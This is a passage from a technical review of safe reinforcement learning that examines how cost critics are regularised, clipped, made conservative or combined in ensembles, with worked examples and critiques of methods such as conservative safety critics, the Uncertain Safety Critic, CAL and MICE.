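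Simsir and colleagues varied the discount factor of their risk critic and found that higher values made the policy more cautious, especially on a running task. They settled on 0.9, the same as the effective discount factor of SMPO's penalised critic. Their algorithm can work with such a short horizon because a separate reward critic, with a discount factor of 0.99, propagates the penalties for predicted risk further back. A hazard 50 steps away adds almost nothing to the current penalty, but the reward critic's estimates still include the larger penalties just before it.

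These experiments suggest that a shorter horizon can be useful, but they don't support any particular value of β. Half a second is long enough for a robot to recover its balance, but a wheeled robot steering around a hazard may need more or less time.

### Removing a floor

The closest thing to an ablation of a value cap is a remark by Simsir and colleagues about a baseline. They trained SAC-Lagrangian with a cost critic that could predict negative values. True values had to lie between 0 and 100, but the predictions fell to about −800 and the return collapsed. They therefore kept the critic's predictions at zero or above in their experiments.

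Selection and bootstrapping can explain this, since without a floor they can push predictions below the lowest possible cost. The process continues unless the agent tries the actions and learns their true cost faster than the error grows. Simsir and colleagues do not say how many runs failed or on which tasks, so this is a report of one failure, not a controlled comparison. Still, an error of that size is good evidence for using a floor at zero.

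An output penalty would also have helped here, because it pulls both negative and positive predictions towards zero. In SMPO, the ReLU in the output layer already prevents negative predictions, so the penalty can only lower predicted cost.

None of these experiments tests an upper cap, which is the part of SMPO's range that could hide real danger.

### Clipping changes and gradients

Change clipping became common through implementations of PPO. The usual version computes two squared errors, one for the new prediction and one for that prediction clipped to within a set distance of the old one, and trains on the larger. This limits only movement towards the target. Suppose the old prediction is 0, the target is 2.5 and the limit is 0.2. Once the new prediction passes 0.2, the clipped error is larger and constant, so the gradient is zero and learning from that example stops. If the prediction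 moves the wrong way, to −0.5, the unclipped error is larger and training continues.

The main studies of change clipping date from 2020 and concern reward. Engstrom and colleagues, in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found that a set of implementation details that included change clipping accounted for most of PPO's advantage over an older algorithm. Andrychowicz and colleagues, in *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five control tasks. They advised against change clipping because it hurt performance at every limit they tried.

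There is little reason to expect better results for cost. In most states the predicted cost barely changes between updates, so the limit has no effect. It matters mainly where the agent has just discovered a danger and the prediction should rise quickly. A limit of 0.2 is also much stricter for a critic with values up to 100 than for one trained on rescaled returns.

The case for gradient-norm clipping is stronger, at least in its effect on reward. *Policy Gradient with Second Order Momentum* (2025) tested it on three algorithms that update a policy from sampled returns. The table gives the mean final return, with the standard deviation in brackets.

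| Algorithm | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 202.7 (24.0) | 370.5 (38.7) |
| Hessian policy gradient | 147.0 (24.5) | 392.8 (0.6) |
| Runge–Kutta | 314.2 (66.3) | 383.1 (7.2) |

Clipping raised the return in all three cases and reduced the spread in two. According to the paper, this is because clipping prevents rare, very large updates that undo earlier learning. But the experiment clipped the policy's gradients, so it provides no direct evidence about critics.

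*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) clipped the gradients of the policy, the critic and the image encoder separately, at a norm of 1 or 10, and compared this with other ways to stabilise training. Normalising the activations before the last layer gave the best average return and the least variation, while many of the alternatives reduced the return. The paper also warns that a bad policy can easily have low variance. This also applies to safety experiments, since the safety cost of a robot that hardly moves varies very little.

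When violations are rare, a large gradient in a cost critic is often the first sign of a new danger. Clipping that gradient can produce the underestimate calculated earlier. A sensible experiment would record how often clipping occurs in batches with and without violations.

Simsir and colleagues' baselines don't isolate the effect of gradient clipping. For SAC-Lagrangian they clipped gradients at a norm of 40 on the Goal tasks and not at all on the others, but they also changed the network, the learning rates and the way λ is updated. The policy's learning rate clearly mattered, since raising it from 0.000005 to 0.0003 reduced the return on PointGoal1 to about zero. An ablation of clipping would have to hold such settings fixed.

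*EasyPPO* (2026) describes a related method that gives noisy examples less weight before any clipping. It trains critics for language models and samples several answers to each prompt. Once the critic is fairly accurate, prompts with widely varying rewards dominate its gradients, so the method reduces their weight. A prompt whose answers all get the same reward counts about twice as much as one where a single answer gets the maximum and the rest get the minimum. This may be sensible for reward, but applied unchanged to cost, it would give a prompt that produced one violation about half the weight of a prompt that produced none.

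### Regularisers borrowed from reward critics

Researchers have tested normalisation much more thoroughly on reward critics than on cost critics. One form, spectral normalisation, divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) applied it to a single layer of an Atari-playing agent, which then matched Rainbow, a more elaborate agent that combines several training improvements. They recovered most of the gain by changing only the size of the parameter updates, so the benefit came largely from how the network learned rather than from a limit on the functions it could represent.

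This matters for SMPO because an output penalty also changes the critic's effective learning rate. At β = 0.1 the change is only about 10 per cent, so it probably doesn't explain much, but a careful ablation would retune the learning rate for the version without the penalty.

Spectral normalisation can also be too strong. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) reports that it harmed an on-policy algorithm when many copies of the environment ran in parallel. Without it, the same algorithm did about as well as PPO on a set of simulated robot tasks. The paper suggests that keeping the critic's slope below 1 may have been too restrictive. That limit would be a serious problem for a cost critic with values up to 100, because predicted cost may have to rise steeply at the edge of a hazard.

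*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) tested layer normalisation by training SAC on a two-legged walking task with many critic updates per step. Each of 32 random seeds was run with and without layer normalisation. An automatic alarm for runaway growth in the critic's values flagged 17 of the ordinary runs and none of the normalised ones. If normalisation had no effect, a result this one-sided would have a probability of about 1 in 65,000. But in the 15 pairs where neither run triggered the alarm, the normalised runs reached only about a third of the ordinary runs' return.

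So a steadier critic can produce a much worse policy. Over-regularisation might have a different effect in an algorithm that follows the gradient of a cost critic. If it flattened the critic, the policy would get a weaker safety signal and might break more rules while keeping its reward. The extra violations would then appear in the cost curve, although a rise in λ could partly mask them.

Better value estimates don't guarantee a better policy. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) examined SAC agents with small policy networks, whose reward critics tend to underestimate returns. It tested layer and spectral normalisation, weight decay of 0.01, a penalty on the distance from the initial parameters, and resetting the critic's last layer every 50,000 steps. Many of these reduced the underestimation but improved performance little.

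How far this applies to cost depends on the algorithm. Correcting a uniform underestimate of cost would hardly change PPO-Lagrangian's policy, but it could change SMPO's a lot when cost is near the budget.

Batch normalisation is riskier for cost critics because it rescales activations using the mean and spread of the current batch. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that using stored averages when the critic evaluates the policy's actions gave stable training and better results than a critic without normalisation, while using statistics from the current batch made performance much worse. When violations are rare, most batches contain few or no dangerous states, so the prediction for a dangerous state could depend on the other states in its batch. *FlashSAC* (2026), a method for training robots, still uses batch rather than layer normalisation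 because large batches from varied data give it more information, but that reason is weaker when the important states are rare.

The disagreement penalty of Wu, Zhang and colleagues needs the most care because it would have opposite effects on reward and cost estimates. SAC uses the lower of two reward predictions in its targets, so reducing disagreement raises the reward estimate. A cautious cost critic would use the higher of two predictions, so the same penalty would lower the cost estimate. If two cost critics predict 4 and 8, the algorithm uses 8. If the penalty moves them to 5 and 7, it uses 7, although the agent has learned nothing new about the danger.

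Disagreement between cost critics can be a useful sign that the data are too sparse to tell whether an action is safe, although disagreement between reward critics may be mostly a nuisance. *BCPPO* (2026) trains several cost critics in the ordinary way and penalises the policy for actions on which they disagree. This penalty applies only when λ is above zero, so an agent comfortably within its budget can still explore actions whose cost is uncertain.

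## Experiments with penalties that raise cost estimates

Unlike Zhang and Guo, who penalise high predictions, Bharadhwaj and colleagues penalise low ones. They reason that an agent should explore cautiously, because a robot that falls may be too damaged to try again. Their conservative penalty raises the predicted risk of actions that the policy favours but that rarely appear in its data.

### The reversed penalty

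The penalty comes from conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and others introduced in 2020 for agents that learn from a fixed set of past data. Such an agent cannot try an unfamiliar action to find out whether its predicted reward is realistic, so conservative Q-learning lowers the predicted reward of actions that the data cover poorly. For a critic that predicts failure, caution means a higher prediction, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign. Their critic minimises

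α (E_D[Q_C(s,a)] − E_π[Q_C(s,a)]) + ½ E_D[(Q_C(s,a) − y)²]

The last term is the usual squared difference between the prediction and the bootstrapped target y. E_D averages over the states and actions in the replay buffer. E_π uses the same states but draws the actions from the current policy. Minimising the expression lowers predictions for recorded actions and raises them for actions the policy would choose now. The weight α, set to 0.5, controls the strength of both effects.

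If the critic stores a separate number for each state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q_C(s,a) = y + α (π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1)

where μ(a|s) is the share of action a among the buffer's actions in state s. Suppose the policy picks an action half the time, but the action makes up only a quarter of the buffer. The prediction is then 0.5 above the target, which is a large increase for a probability. If the policy and the buffer match, the penalty has no effect.

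The formula also shows that the penalty lowers some predictions, even though it raises them on average over the policy's actions. If an action is always fatal and the policy has stopped choosing it, π is zero and the predicted risk falls from 1 to 0.5. A neural network would blur this pattern, because its predictions for similar actions share parameters.

Bootstrapping can turn a slight mismatch into a large overestimate. Suppose the policy picks two actions equally often, while the buffer contains them in a 55 to 45 ratio. The penalty then raises the average prediction by 0.005. If the same mismatch occurs in every state and γ is 0.99, the increases add up to about 0.5, so a perfectly safe policy would seem to have an even chance of failing.

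### A threshold close to zero

For screening actions, Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the risk threshold in each round of training to

(1 − γ)(d − F)

where d is the allowed probability of failure per episode and F is the failure rate in the previous round. In their main comparison d is 0.03 and γ is 0.99, so the threshold can never exceed 0.0003. It starts at zero, and it is negative whenever more than 3 per cent of the previous round's episodes failed.

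Few predictions are likely to pass such a test. The agent then falls back on the least risky of 100 sampled actions, which only requires ranking them by predicted risk. One passage in the paper describes a simpler rule, in which the agent always samples 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, so the threshold would never affect the choice.

This may explain why Bharadhwaj and colleagues found nearly the same performance with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5. A hundredfold change in the penalty should greatly alter the level of the predictions, but the screening step hardly uses the level, and neither does the policy update, which relies on the cost advantage. The penalty can still help by changing how actions are ranked, since it makes unfamiliar actions look worse than familiar ones. That would partly offset selection bias.

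### The bound on failure

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that the policy fails after an update. With high probability,

P(failure) ≤ d + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ M/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. The policy-change limit δ is how far the new policy's action probabilities may move from the old ones, measured by KL divergence. M is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign.

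With their settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is

√0.02 × 0.99 × M / 0.0001 ≈ 1,400 M

Suppose that in one state the new policy is one percentage point more likely to take a fatal action, and that the alternative is safe. Then M is at least 0.01 and the last term is at least 14. A bound of 14 on a probability is useless, since no probability can exceed 1. Unless the Δ term lowers the bound, M would have to be below about 0.0007 for the bound to fall below 1.

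The Δ term can help, because γ also magnifies it. An average overestimate of 0.14 in the cost advantage would cancel the 14 in this example. But Δ measures errors in the advantage, so raising every prediction by the same amount does not increase Δ. To guarantee a failure probability below d in every case, Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume the worst value of M, which they put at 2, and derive a minimum for Δ. With their settings, that minimum is about 28. They also cap the critic's predictions at 1, so Δ cannot exceed 2 and cannot reach that minimum.

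The proof also assumes that every executed action passes the threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that a large overestimate could stop the agent by leaving it no acceptable action, so they limit the search to 100 draws. They also acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate.

Two further theorems have similar weaknesses. One limits the total number of failures to a multiple of √(SAT), where S and A are the numbers of possible states and actions and T is the number of steps. For a robot with continuous sensor readings, S is infinite, so the bound is infinite too. The proof also drops the term in M, which is valid only if the overestimate outweighs that term.

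According to the other theorem, the safety constraint barely slows learning, but the proof relies on λ decreasing throughout training, and a working multiplier has to rise when the policy exceeds its limit. The update in the paper's appendix would lower λ in that case. Its sign is probably a misprint, because minimising the paper's Lagrangian gives the correct one.

### Five simulated tasks

The experiments are better evidence for the method than the bound is. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks with 500-step episodes.

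| Task | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| A point robot crosses a maze with traps | It spends 25 steps in traps |
| A car crosses a similar maze | It spends 25 steps in traps |
| A Panda robot arm pushes an upright block to a goal | The block topples |
| The same arm pushes a block within a marked area | The block's centre leaves the area |
| A four-legged Laikago robot walks as fast as it can | The robot falls |

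Walking was so difficult that they started every method from a controller already trained to keep the robot standing.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their method with four others: an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm with no safety mechanism, the same algorithm with 10 subtracted from the reward at each failure, Constrained Policy Optimization, and a method that used disagreement among 20 critics as a sign of uncertainty. They report that their method reduced the rate of catastrophic failure by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. Constrained Policy Optimization and the 20-critic method also reached failure rates near zero, but later in training.

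The paper reports these results as curves from four random seeds, with no table of failure rates. It includes no run without the conservative penalty, so the gain could come from picking the least risky of 100 actions, which an ordinary critic could also do.

Stricter limits on the probability of failure led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with the limit set to zero, the agent had "quite a few failures" early in training, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to errors in the critic. At that limit the threshold is never positive, so the agent almost always chose the action with the lowest predicted risk. It still failed because the critic could not yet predict which actions were dangerous.

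The conservative penalty can do little about this because, at the start of training, the buffer contains mostly actions from a policy close to the current one, so π/μ is close to 1 and the penalty is small. Labelled safety data help more. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues added 1,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe to the buffer on the car task, every method failed less often, and theirs improved most.

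### Flattened slopes

A conservative critic may keep blocking safe actions because it gets no data about them. *C-MCTS* (2023) plans by searching a tree of possible actions and uses a safety critic to cut off branches with a high predicted cost. The paper describes the effect of overestimating cost as safe but potentially conservative. This trade-off suits training in a simulator, where the violations that correct an underestimate do no harm.

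In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell and colleagues raise a different objection, about the slope of the predicted costs. They train their policies with DDPG, so each update follows this slope. They argue that if a conservative critic assigns high costs across large regions, the predictions no longer distinguish dangerous actions from unfamiliar but safe ones. In safe regions, the inflated costs interfere with learning from reward. When λ is high, nearly every action may look unsafe and learning stalls.

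Inflating predictions flattens the slope if they reach a ceiling or if safe actions are inflated more than dangerous ones. A uniform increase alone leaves the slope unchanged. Suppose a safe action has a predicted risk of 0.3 and a dangerous one 0.8. Adding 0.7 to both, with a cap at 1, gives 1 for both and removes the difference. Adding 0.4 only to the safe action, because it is unfamiliar, gives 0.7 and 0.8 and removes most of the difference. Bethell and colleagues' critics predict cumulative cost, so uneven inflation seems more likely than a ceiling in their experiments.

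An experiment tested the argument by comparing three critics' maps of predicted cost with the true map on CarGoal2, a task in which a car must reach a target among 20 hazards. The paper's own critic, the Uncertain Safety Critic, is listed third in the table. Lower values are better in every row.

| Measure | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the slope | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
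| Error in the contrast between safe and dangerous areas | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Error in how concentrated the predicted danger is | 2.50 | 3.02 | 2.16 |

The conservative critic had the least accurate slope and the most diffuse map. Bethell and colleagues' critic had a slope error 83 per cent lower than the plain critic's and 95 per cent lower than the conservative critic's. The conservative critic's slope error is uncertain, with a reported spread of 1.37.

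These measurements support the claim that the conservative critic distorts slopes, but they do not show that it flattens them, because squared error is the same whether a slope is too shallow or too steep by a given amount. The contrast measure is evidence against flattening, because a flattened map should separate safe from dangerous areas poorly, and the conservative critic separated them best. Bethell and colleagues attribute its good contrast to uniform inflation, but uniform inflation would leave the contrast unchanged.

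The maps also appear to show how predicted cost varies with the car's position, whereas the policy update depends on how it varies with the action, such as the force on each wheel. A critic with sharp hazard boundaries on a map may well have better gradients with respect to the action too, but measuring those directly would be a stronger test.

### The Uncertain Safety Critic

The Uncertain Safety Critic is designed to concentrate caution where the critic has little data or predicts high costs. For each example in a training batch, it computes an uncertainty score

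u = gᵀ (Σ g_i g_iᵀ + kI)⁻¹ g

where g is the derivative of the prediction with respect to all the network's parameters, the sum runs over the batch, I is the identity matrix and k is a small constant that makes the inverse possible. In a critic that stores a separate number for each state and action, u is about 1 divided by the number of times the example occurs in the batch. An example that occurs once has a score near 1, and one that occurs five times has a score near 0.2.

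In a large network, this formula would hardly distinguish between examples. Bethell and colleagues use batches of 64 and a network with more than 65,000 parameters, so the 64 derivatives will usually point in independent directions. If k is small enough, every example then scores close to 1. But Bethell and colleagues report scores that vary and rise with the prediction error, so their implementation may use an approximation that behaves differently from the printed formula.

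The method turns the score into a weight:

w = log(1 + u) × (2 if the predicted cost is above the batch average, otherwise 1)

A score of 1 gives a weight of 0.69, which doubles to 1.39 if the predicted cost is above average. A score of 0.1 gives 0.10 or 0.19. Because the doubling depends on predicted cost, it does not apply to a dangerous action to which the critic wrongly assigns a low cost, where extra caution would be most useful.

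The weight multiplies a penalty that compares the recorded action with randomly chosen alternatives. Let z be a predicted cost after subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. The printed penalty is, in essence,

½ w [log Σ exp(z of each alternative) − z of the recorded action]

The logarithm of the sum behaves like a smooth maximum, so it depends mostly on the alternatives with the highest predicted costs. Training minimises the penalty, which lowers the predicted cost of the alternatives and raises that of the recorded action, the opposite of what a conservative cost critic should do.

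The explanation below the formula describes a penalty that grows when the alternatives appear safer than the recorded action. Minimising that penalty would raise the alternatives' predicted costs, as a conservative method should, but the printed formula has the opposite sign. Bethell and colleagues print the same formula in the shorter version, published at a conference in 2026. Anyone reproducing the method should check which sign the released code uses. If the experiments used the printed sign, their results would be evidence for lowering the cost estimates of unfamiliar actions.

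Bethell and colleagues also present a proof that drawing the alternatives uniformly makes the critic more cautious than drawing them from the policy. The proof concerns the penalty's size, but a larger penalty need not have a stronger effect. The derivatives of the logarithm of the sum with respect to the alternatives' standardised costs always add up to 1, so its total effect on those costs is the same whatever its size.

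After each critic update, a refinement step revises the predictions for the most uncertain examples in the batch. It finds each example's nearest neighbours among those the critic predicts confidently, and trains the prediction towards an average of their costs that gives closer neighbours more weight. For example, if two neighbours at distances 1 and 3 have costs of 4 and 8, the target is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. Another term discourages large changes from the critic's previous predictions. Bethell and colleagues argue that without this step, the critic could go on penalising poorly covered regions indefinitely.

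Interpolation can hide a small hazard, because the refinement step lowers the predicted cost of a rarely visited dangerous state if all its neighbours are safe. The formula may have a larger problem, because its notation suggests that it averages the recorded costs of single steps, while the critic predicts cumulative cost. Suppose a car is five steps from a hazard zone, where it will spend ten steps at a cost of 0.2 each. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, the correct prediction is about 1.24. If all the neighbouring states have a current cost of zero, the refinement step would pull this prediction towards zero, much as an output penalty does.

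### Rewards and costs during training

Bethell and colleagues tested the critics on four car navigation tasks, a reaching task for a robot arm (FetchReach) and a running robot with a speed limit (HalfCheetah). They trained each method five times. All the methods that use a safety critic build on DDPG, so this experiment compares plain and conservative critics more closely than Bharadhwaj and colleagues do. Each cell gives the average reward and then the average cost per episode during training.

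| Task | Budget | DDPG without safety training | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.02 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
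| FetchReach | 5.0 | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The agent trained with the conservative critic had a lower cost than the one trained with the plain critic on only two of the six tasks, CarGoal2 and CarButton1. A penalty meant to raise cost estimates therefore did not reliably make the agent safer. The Goal tasks provide little evidence about any of the methods, because even the agent without safety training came close to the cost budget.

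The main claim for the Uncertain Safety Critic is that it reduces violations by about 40 per cent. In the shorter version of the paper, Bethell and colleagues state that the reduction of nearly 40 per cent on CarButton1 is relative to the agent without safety training. Cost fell from 9.50 to 6.02, a reduction of 37 per cent. The plain and conservative critics had lower costs on the same task, at 5.96 and 5.57, but all three critics exceeded the budget of 5. The PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues met the budget with a cost of 4.50, but its reward was only 2.49.

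The three critics' costs on CarButton1 differ little compared with the reported spreads, which are all above 2. The Uncertain Safety Critic's advantage there is a higher reward at a similar cost. It also had the highest reward of the four agents on CarGoal2, CarButton2 and FetchReach. It stayed within the budget on two of the six tasks, CarGoal1 and FetchReach.

Removing the refinement step raised the cost on every task, for example from 6.32 to 8.02 on CarButton2. On the four car tasks, the version without refinement had a higher cost than the conservative critic and an equal or higher reward. So the uncertainty weighting seems to have favoured reward there, while the refinement step reduced violations. This is surprising, since the step was meant to remove excess caution. Perhaps more accurate predictions make the agent safer even when they are lower. The full method took up to twice as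 long to train as the others.

### Success rates after training

Bethell and colleagues then ran the trained agents ten times on each task. The button tasks separated them most clearly.

| Agent | CarButton1: success | CarButton1: cost | CarButton2: success | CarButton2: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG without safety training | 90% | 71.4 | 100% | 31.3 |
| PID Lagrangian | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 100% | 43.7 | 100% | 47.3 |
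| Plain critic | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Conservative critic | 70% | 7.9 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 100% | 15.9 | 100% | 13.6 |

These costs are probably in different units from the budget. In training, each contact with a hazard cost 0.2, so an average over ten runs would be a multiple of 0.02. The averages for the car tasks after training are all multiples of 0.1, as they would be if each contact cost 1. If so, the Uncertain Safety Critic's costs on the two button tasks would be about 3.2 and 2.7 in the budget's units, both within the budget of 5.

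The Uncertain Safety Critic had a 100 per cent success rate and much lower costs than Constrained Policy Optimization. Its lead over the conservative critic is less certain, because ten runs are too few to distinguish a 100 per cent success rate from 70 or 80 per cent. The conservative critic also had half the Uncertain Safety Critic's cost on CarButton1.

The plain critic's agent had no violations on either button task, but it never succeeded on CarButton2, where the conservative critic's agent succeeded in eight runs out of ten. The opposite would be expected if raising cost estimates only made an agent more timid. The multiplier λ might explain this result. Bethell and colleagues update λ from measured costs, so if a critic's slopes do not help the policy avoid hazards, violations continue and λ keeps rising until cost outweighs reward and the agent stops attempting the task. Plots of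 λ during training would show whether this happened.

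## Experiments with ensembles and corrected cost estimates

A conservative penalty makes a critic more cautious during training, and bootstrapping can amplify that caution. Wu and colleagues instead add caution after training. They train several cost critics side by side, without changing how each one is trained, and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the data are too sparse to trust any one of them.

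### Adding disagreement to the average

The critics have the same structure and learn from the same data, but start from different random parameters. Where data are plentiful they should end up agreeing, and where data are scarce their different starting points still show. The policy and the multiplier λ both use the estimate

Q_C = mean of the critics + k × their standard deviation

where k sets the degree of caution. Wu and colleagues use four critics for running robots and six for Safety Gym. They set k to 0.5 on every task but one, where it is 0.8.

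Suppose four critics predict costs of 1.6, 2.2, 2.4 and 3.0 for an unfamiliar action. The mean is 2.3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so with k = 0.5 the estimate is 2.55. For a familiar action they predict 2.4, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.5, which gives a mean of 2.45, a standard deviation of 0.05 and an estimate of 2.475. The unfamiliar action has the lower mean but the higher estimate. If the budget is 2.5 in the critic's units, only the familiar action meets it. With k = 2, the estimate for the unfamiliar action would be 3.3.

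Averaging reduces selection bias even when k is zero. In the earlier example of ten equally costly actions, the lowest prediction was 1.54 too low on average. If each prediction were the mean of four critics with independent errors, the lowest would be 0.77 too low on average. But critics that learn from the same data share many of their errors, so the real gain is smaller.

Shared errors also weaken the disagreement term. Before the agent has met a hazard, every critic may predict a cost near zero, leaving no disagreement to add. Wu and colleagues saw something similar on PointButton2. Early in training, the corrected estimate was too high for Hopper, a one-legged running robot, but not for PointButton2, which they attribute to the task's sparse costs. The method therefore gives the least protection before the agent has learned about the hazards.

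One advantage over a conservative penalty is that the added caution does not build up, because each critic bootstraps from its own uncorrected prediction. An addition of 0.25 remains 0.25, whereas it could grow to almost 25 with γ = 0.99 if every training target included it. Any underestimate that the critics share still passes through the targets.

### Steadying the multiplier

Wu and colleagues combine the ensemble with an augmented Lagrangian, which subtracts a term (ρ/2)(Q_C − d)² from the policy's objective, where the constant ρ controls the term's strength. This gives the adjusted weight on cost described earlier, max(0, λ − ρ(d − Q_C)), which reacts at once when the estimate crosses the budget. They call the full method Conservative Augmented Lagrangian, or CAL.

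The extra term is partly meant to help the critics by reducing the policy's swings, which keep taking it to new states where the critics' estimates differ. When the policy stays near one solution, it collects more data there, so the disagreement shrinks, and the extra caution with it. Wu and colleagues prove, for an idealised version with continuous updates, that a large enough ρ damps the swings near a local optimum. On their two example tasks, the critics' standard deviation fell towards zero and the corrected estimate approached the true cost.

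The right strength, ρ, varies a lot between tasks. The experiments used 10 for most tasks, 100 for a four-legged robot and 1,000 for two other running robots. At 10, an estimate that is 0.1 over the budget adds 1 to the weight on cost, and at 1,000 it adds 100. Because the weight rises so steeply with the estimate, the level of the estimate matters even more than in an ordinary Lagrangian method.

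### Benchmarks and ablations

The benchmark comparison covers Safety Gym tasks and tasks where robots run under a speed limit, with six random seeds for each method. CAL learned faster than three off-policy competitors and violated the constraints less during training. It earned reward comparable to the best on-policy method on each task, using far fewer samples. None of the five on-policy methods met the budget on every task, although one earned more reward than CAL on several Safety Gym tasks. The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of final values.

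In the ablations, setting k to zero kept the averaged ensemble and removed only the disagreement term. Violations rose markedly, and on PointButton2 and CarButton1 the agent never settled within its budget, so averaging alone was not enough. Larger values of k generally lowered cost, but too large a value limited reward.

Without the steadier multiplier, the agent's performance swung so much that both reward and compliance suffered. Raising k did not make up for its absence, since an ensemble with a much larger k but no augmented Lagrangian had more violations during training than the full method with k = 0.5. Adding critics generally lowered cost, more clearly on CarButton2 than on two easier tasks.

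These settings may not transfer to sparser costs. On the running tasks, the cost at each step was the robot's speed, so every step gave the critics some information. CAL also made 20 updates per environment step on most tasks. Li and colleagues later ran CAL with costs of 0 or 1 and found that so many updates quickly made the agent too cautious, so they used one update per step.

### An advertising auction

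Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on a working advertising platform, where a policy bids for slots on behalf of advertisers by adjusting a standard bid by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The policy is supposed to maximise what advertisers pay while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment. The trial lasted four weeks and produced 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers. The policies learned from the stored data only between weeks, so a bad update could not be corrected for seven days. Each advertiser switched between policies trained by different algorithms, to even out differences between advertisers.

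The table gives the results for the last two weeks. The competing methods are CUP, which projects each policy update back towards the constraint; CVPO, which fits the policy to a separately computed safe target; SAC with a PID multiplier; and WCSAC, a risk-averse version of SAC.

| Method | Week 3: payments | Week 3: targets missed | Week 4: payments | Week 4: targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
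| CAL | 208.65 | 18.15% | 226.37 | 17.26% |
| CUP | 59.47 | 20.88% | 95.80 | 19.50% |
| CVPO | 25.20 | 21.38% | 51.06 | 20.52% |
| SAC with PID multiplier | 29.71 | 23.12% | 58.22 | 23.07% |
| WCSAC | 0 | 22.57% | 25.61 | 22.70% |

CAL had the highest payments and the fewest missed targets in both weeks. Its lead in payments is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues rescaled the figures to protect commercial data. The zero for WCSAC probably marks the lowest result rather than no payments, and if so, ratios between the figures are meaningless. The missed targets are easier to interpret, and even CAL missed more than one in six.

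Cost in this trial is, unusually, the negative of the advertiser's sales revenue, so an agent starts each day in violation of the constraint and must generate enough sales to satisfy it. A cautious cost estimate is therefore a low sales forecast. The trial compared whole algorithms, so it shows that CAL can work outside a simulator but not how much the ensemble contributed.

### A memory of unsafe states

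Disagreement cannot reveal a hazard that all the critics underestimate in the same way. Gao and colleagues instead record where the agent has broken rules. Their method, MICE, stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It compresses each state with a fixed random projection, which roughly preserves distances, and finds the ten nearest stored states. A stored state at distance l contributes

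0.001 / (l² + 0.001)

and the extra cost is the square root of the sum, which MICE then normalises. Before normalisation, ten stored states at a distance of 0.1 give an extra cost of 0.95, and ten at a distance of 1 give 0.10. The critic thus receives a graded warning near known hazards without anybody having to design one. The memory cannot help with a kind of hazard that the agent has never met.

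MICE adds the extra cost, multiplied by a weight w, to the observed cost in the training target. Bootstrapping could turn this into a large overestimate, so the algorithm keeps adjusting w. It compares the critic's predictions with the discounted costs of episodes under the current policy, then raises w if the predictions were too low and lowers it if they were too high.

The adjustment also multiplies w by γ^n, where n is the number of updates so far. Gao and colleagues include this factor so that the critic eventually converges to the true cost. The printed formula applies the factor again at every update, so with γ = 0.99 and no further estimation error, w falls below 1 per cent of its starting value in about 30 updates. New underestimates can raise w again, but by update 500 the factor shrinks any such increase about 150-fold. The correction would therefore fade even if a later policy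 change caused underestimation again.

Fading also weakens the paper's safety guarantee. The guarantee improves on that of Constrained Policy Optimization by the expected extra cost, which goes to zero as w does. The rest of the bound has the same form as the one for conservative critics, with (1 − γ)² in the denominator, so it is similarly loose.

The experiments cover four navigation tasks and four running robots with speed limits. Gao and colleagues combined MICE with Constrained Policy Optimization and with the PID Lagrangian method, and trained each agent six times for 10 million steps with a budget of 25. MICE's cost estimates were much higher than its competitors', and its estimation error approached zero. The MICE agents also exceeded their budgets less, with similar or better reward, and Gao and colleagues report no constraint violations during training on the running tasks. The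 results are again presented as curves, which show the direction of the effect better than its size.

An ablation replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and the constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than the constant of 3. This fits the analysis of PPO-Lagrangian, in which a uniform increase in cost cancels out when the algorithm compares actions, so a correction has to be larger near danger to steer the policy away from it.

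### Exploring within a predicted budget

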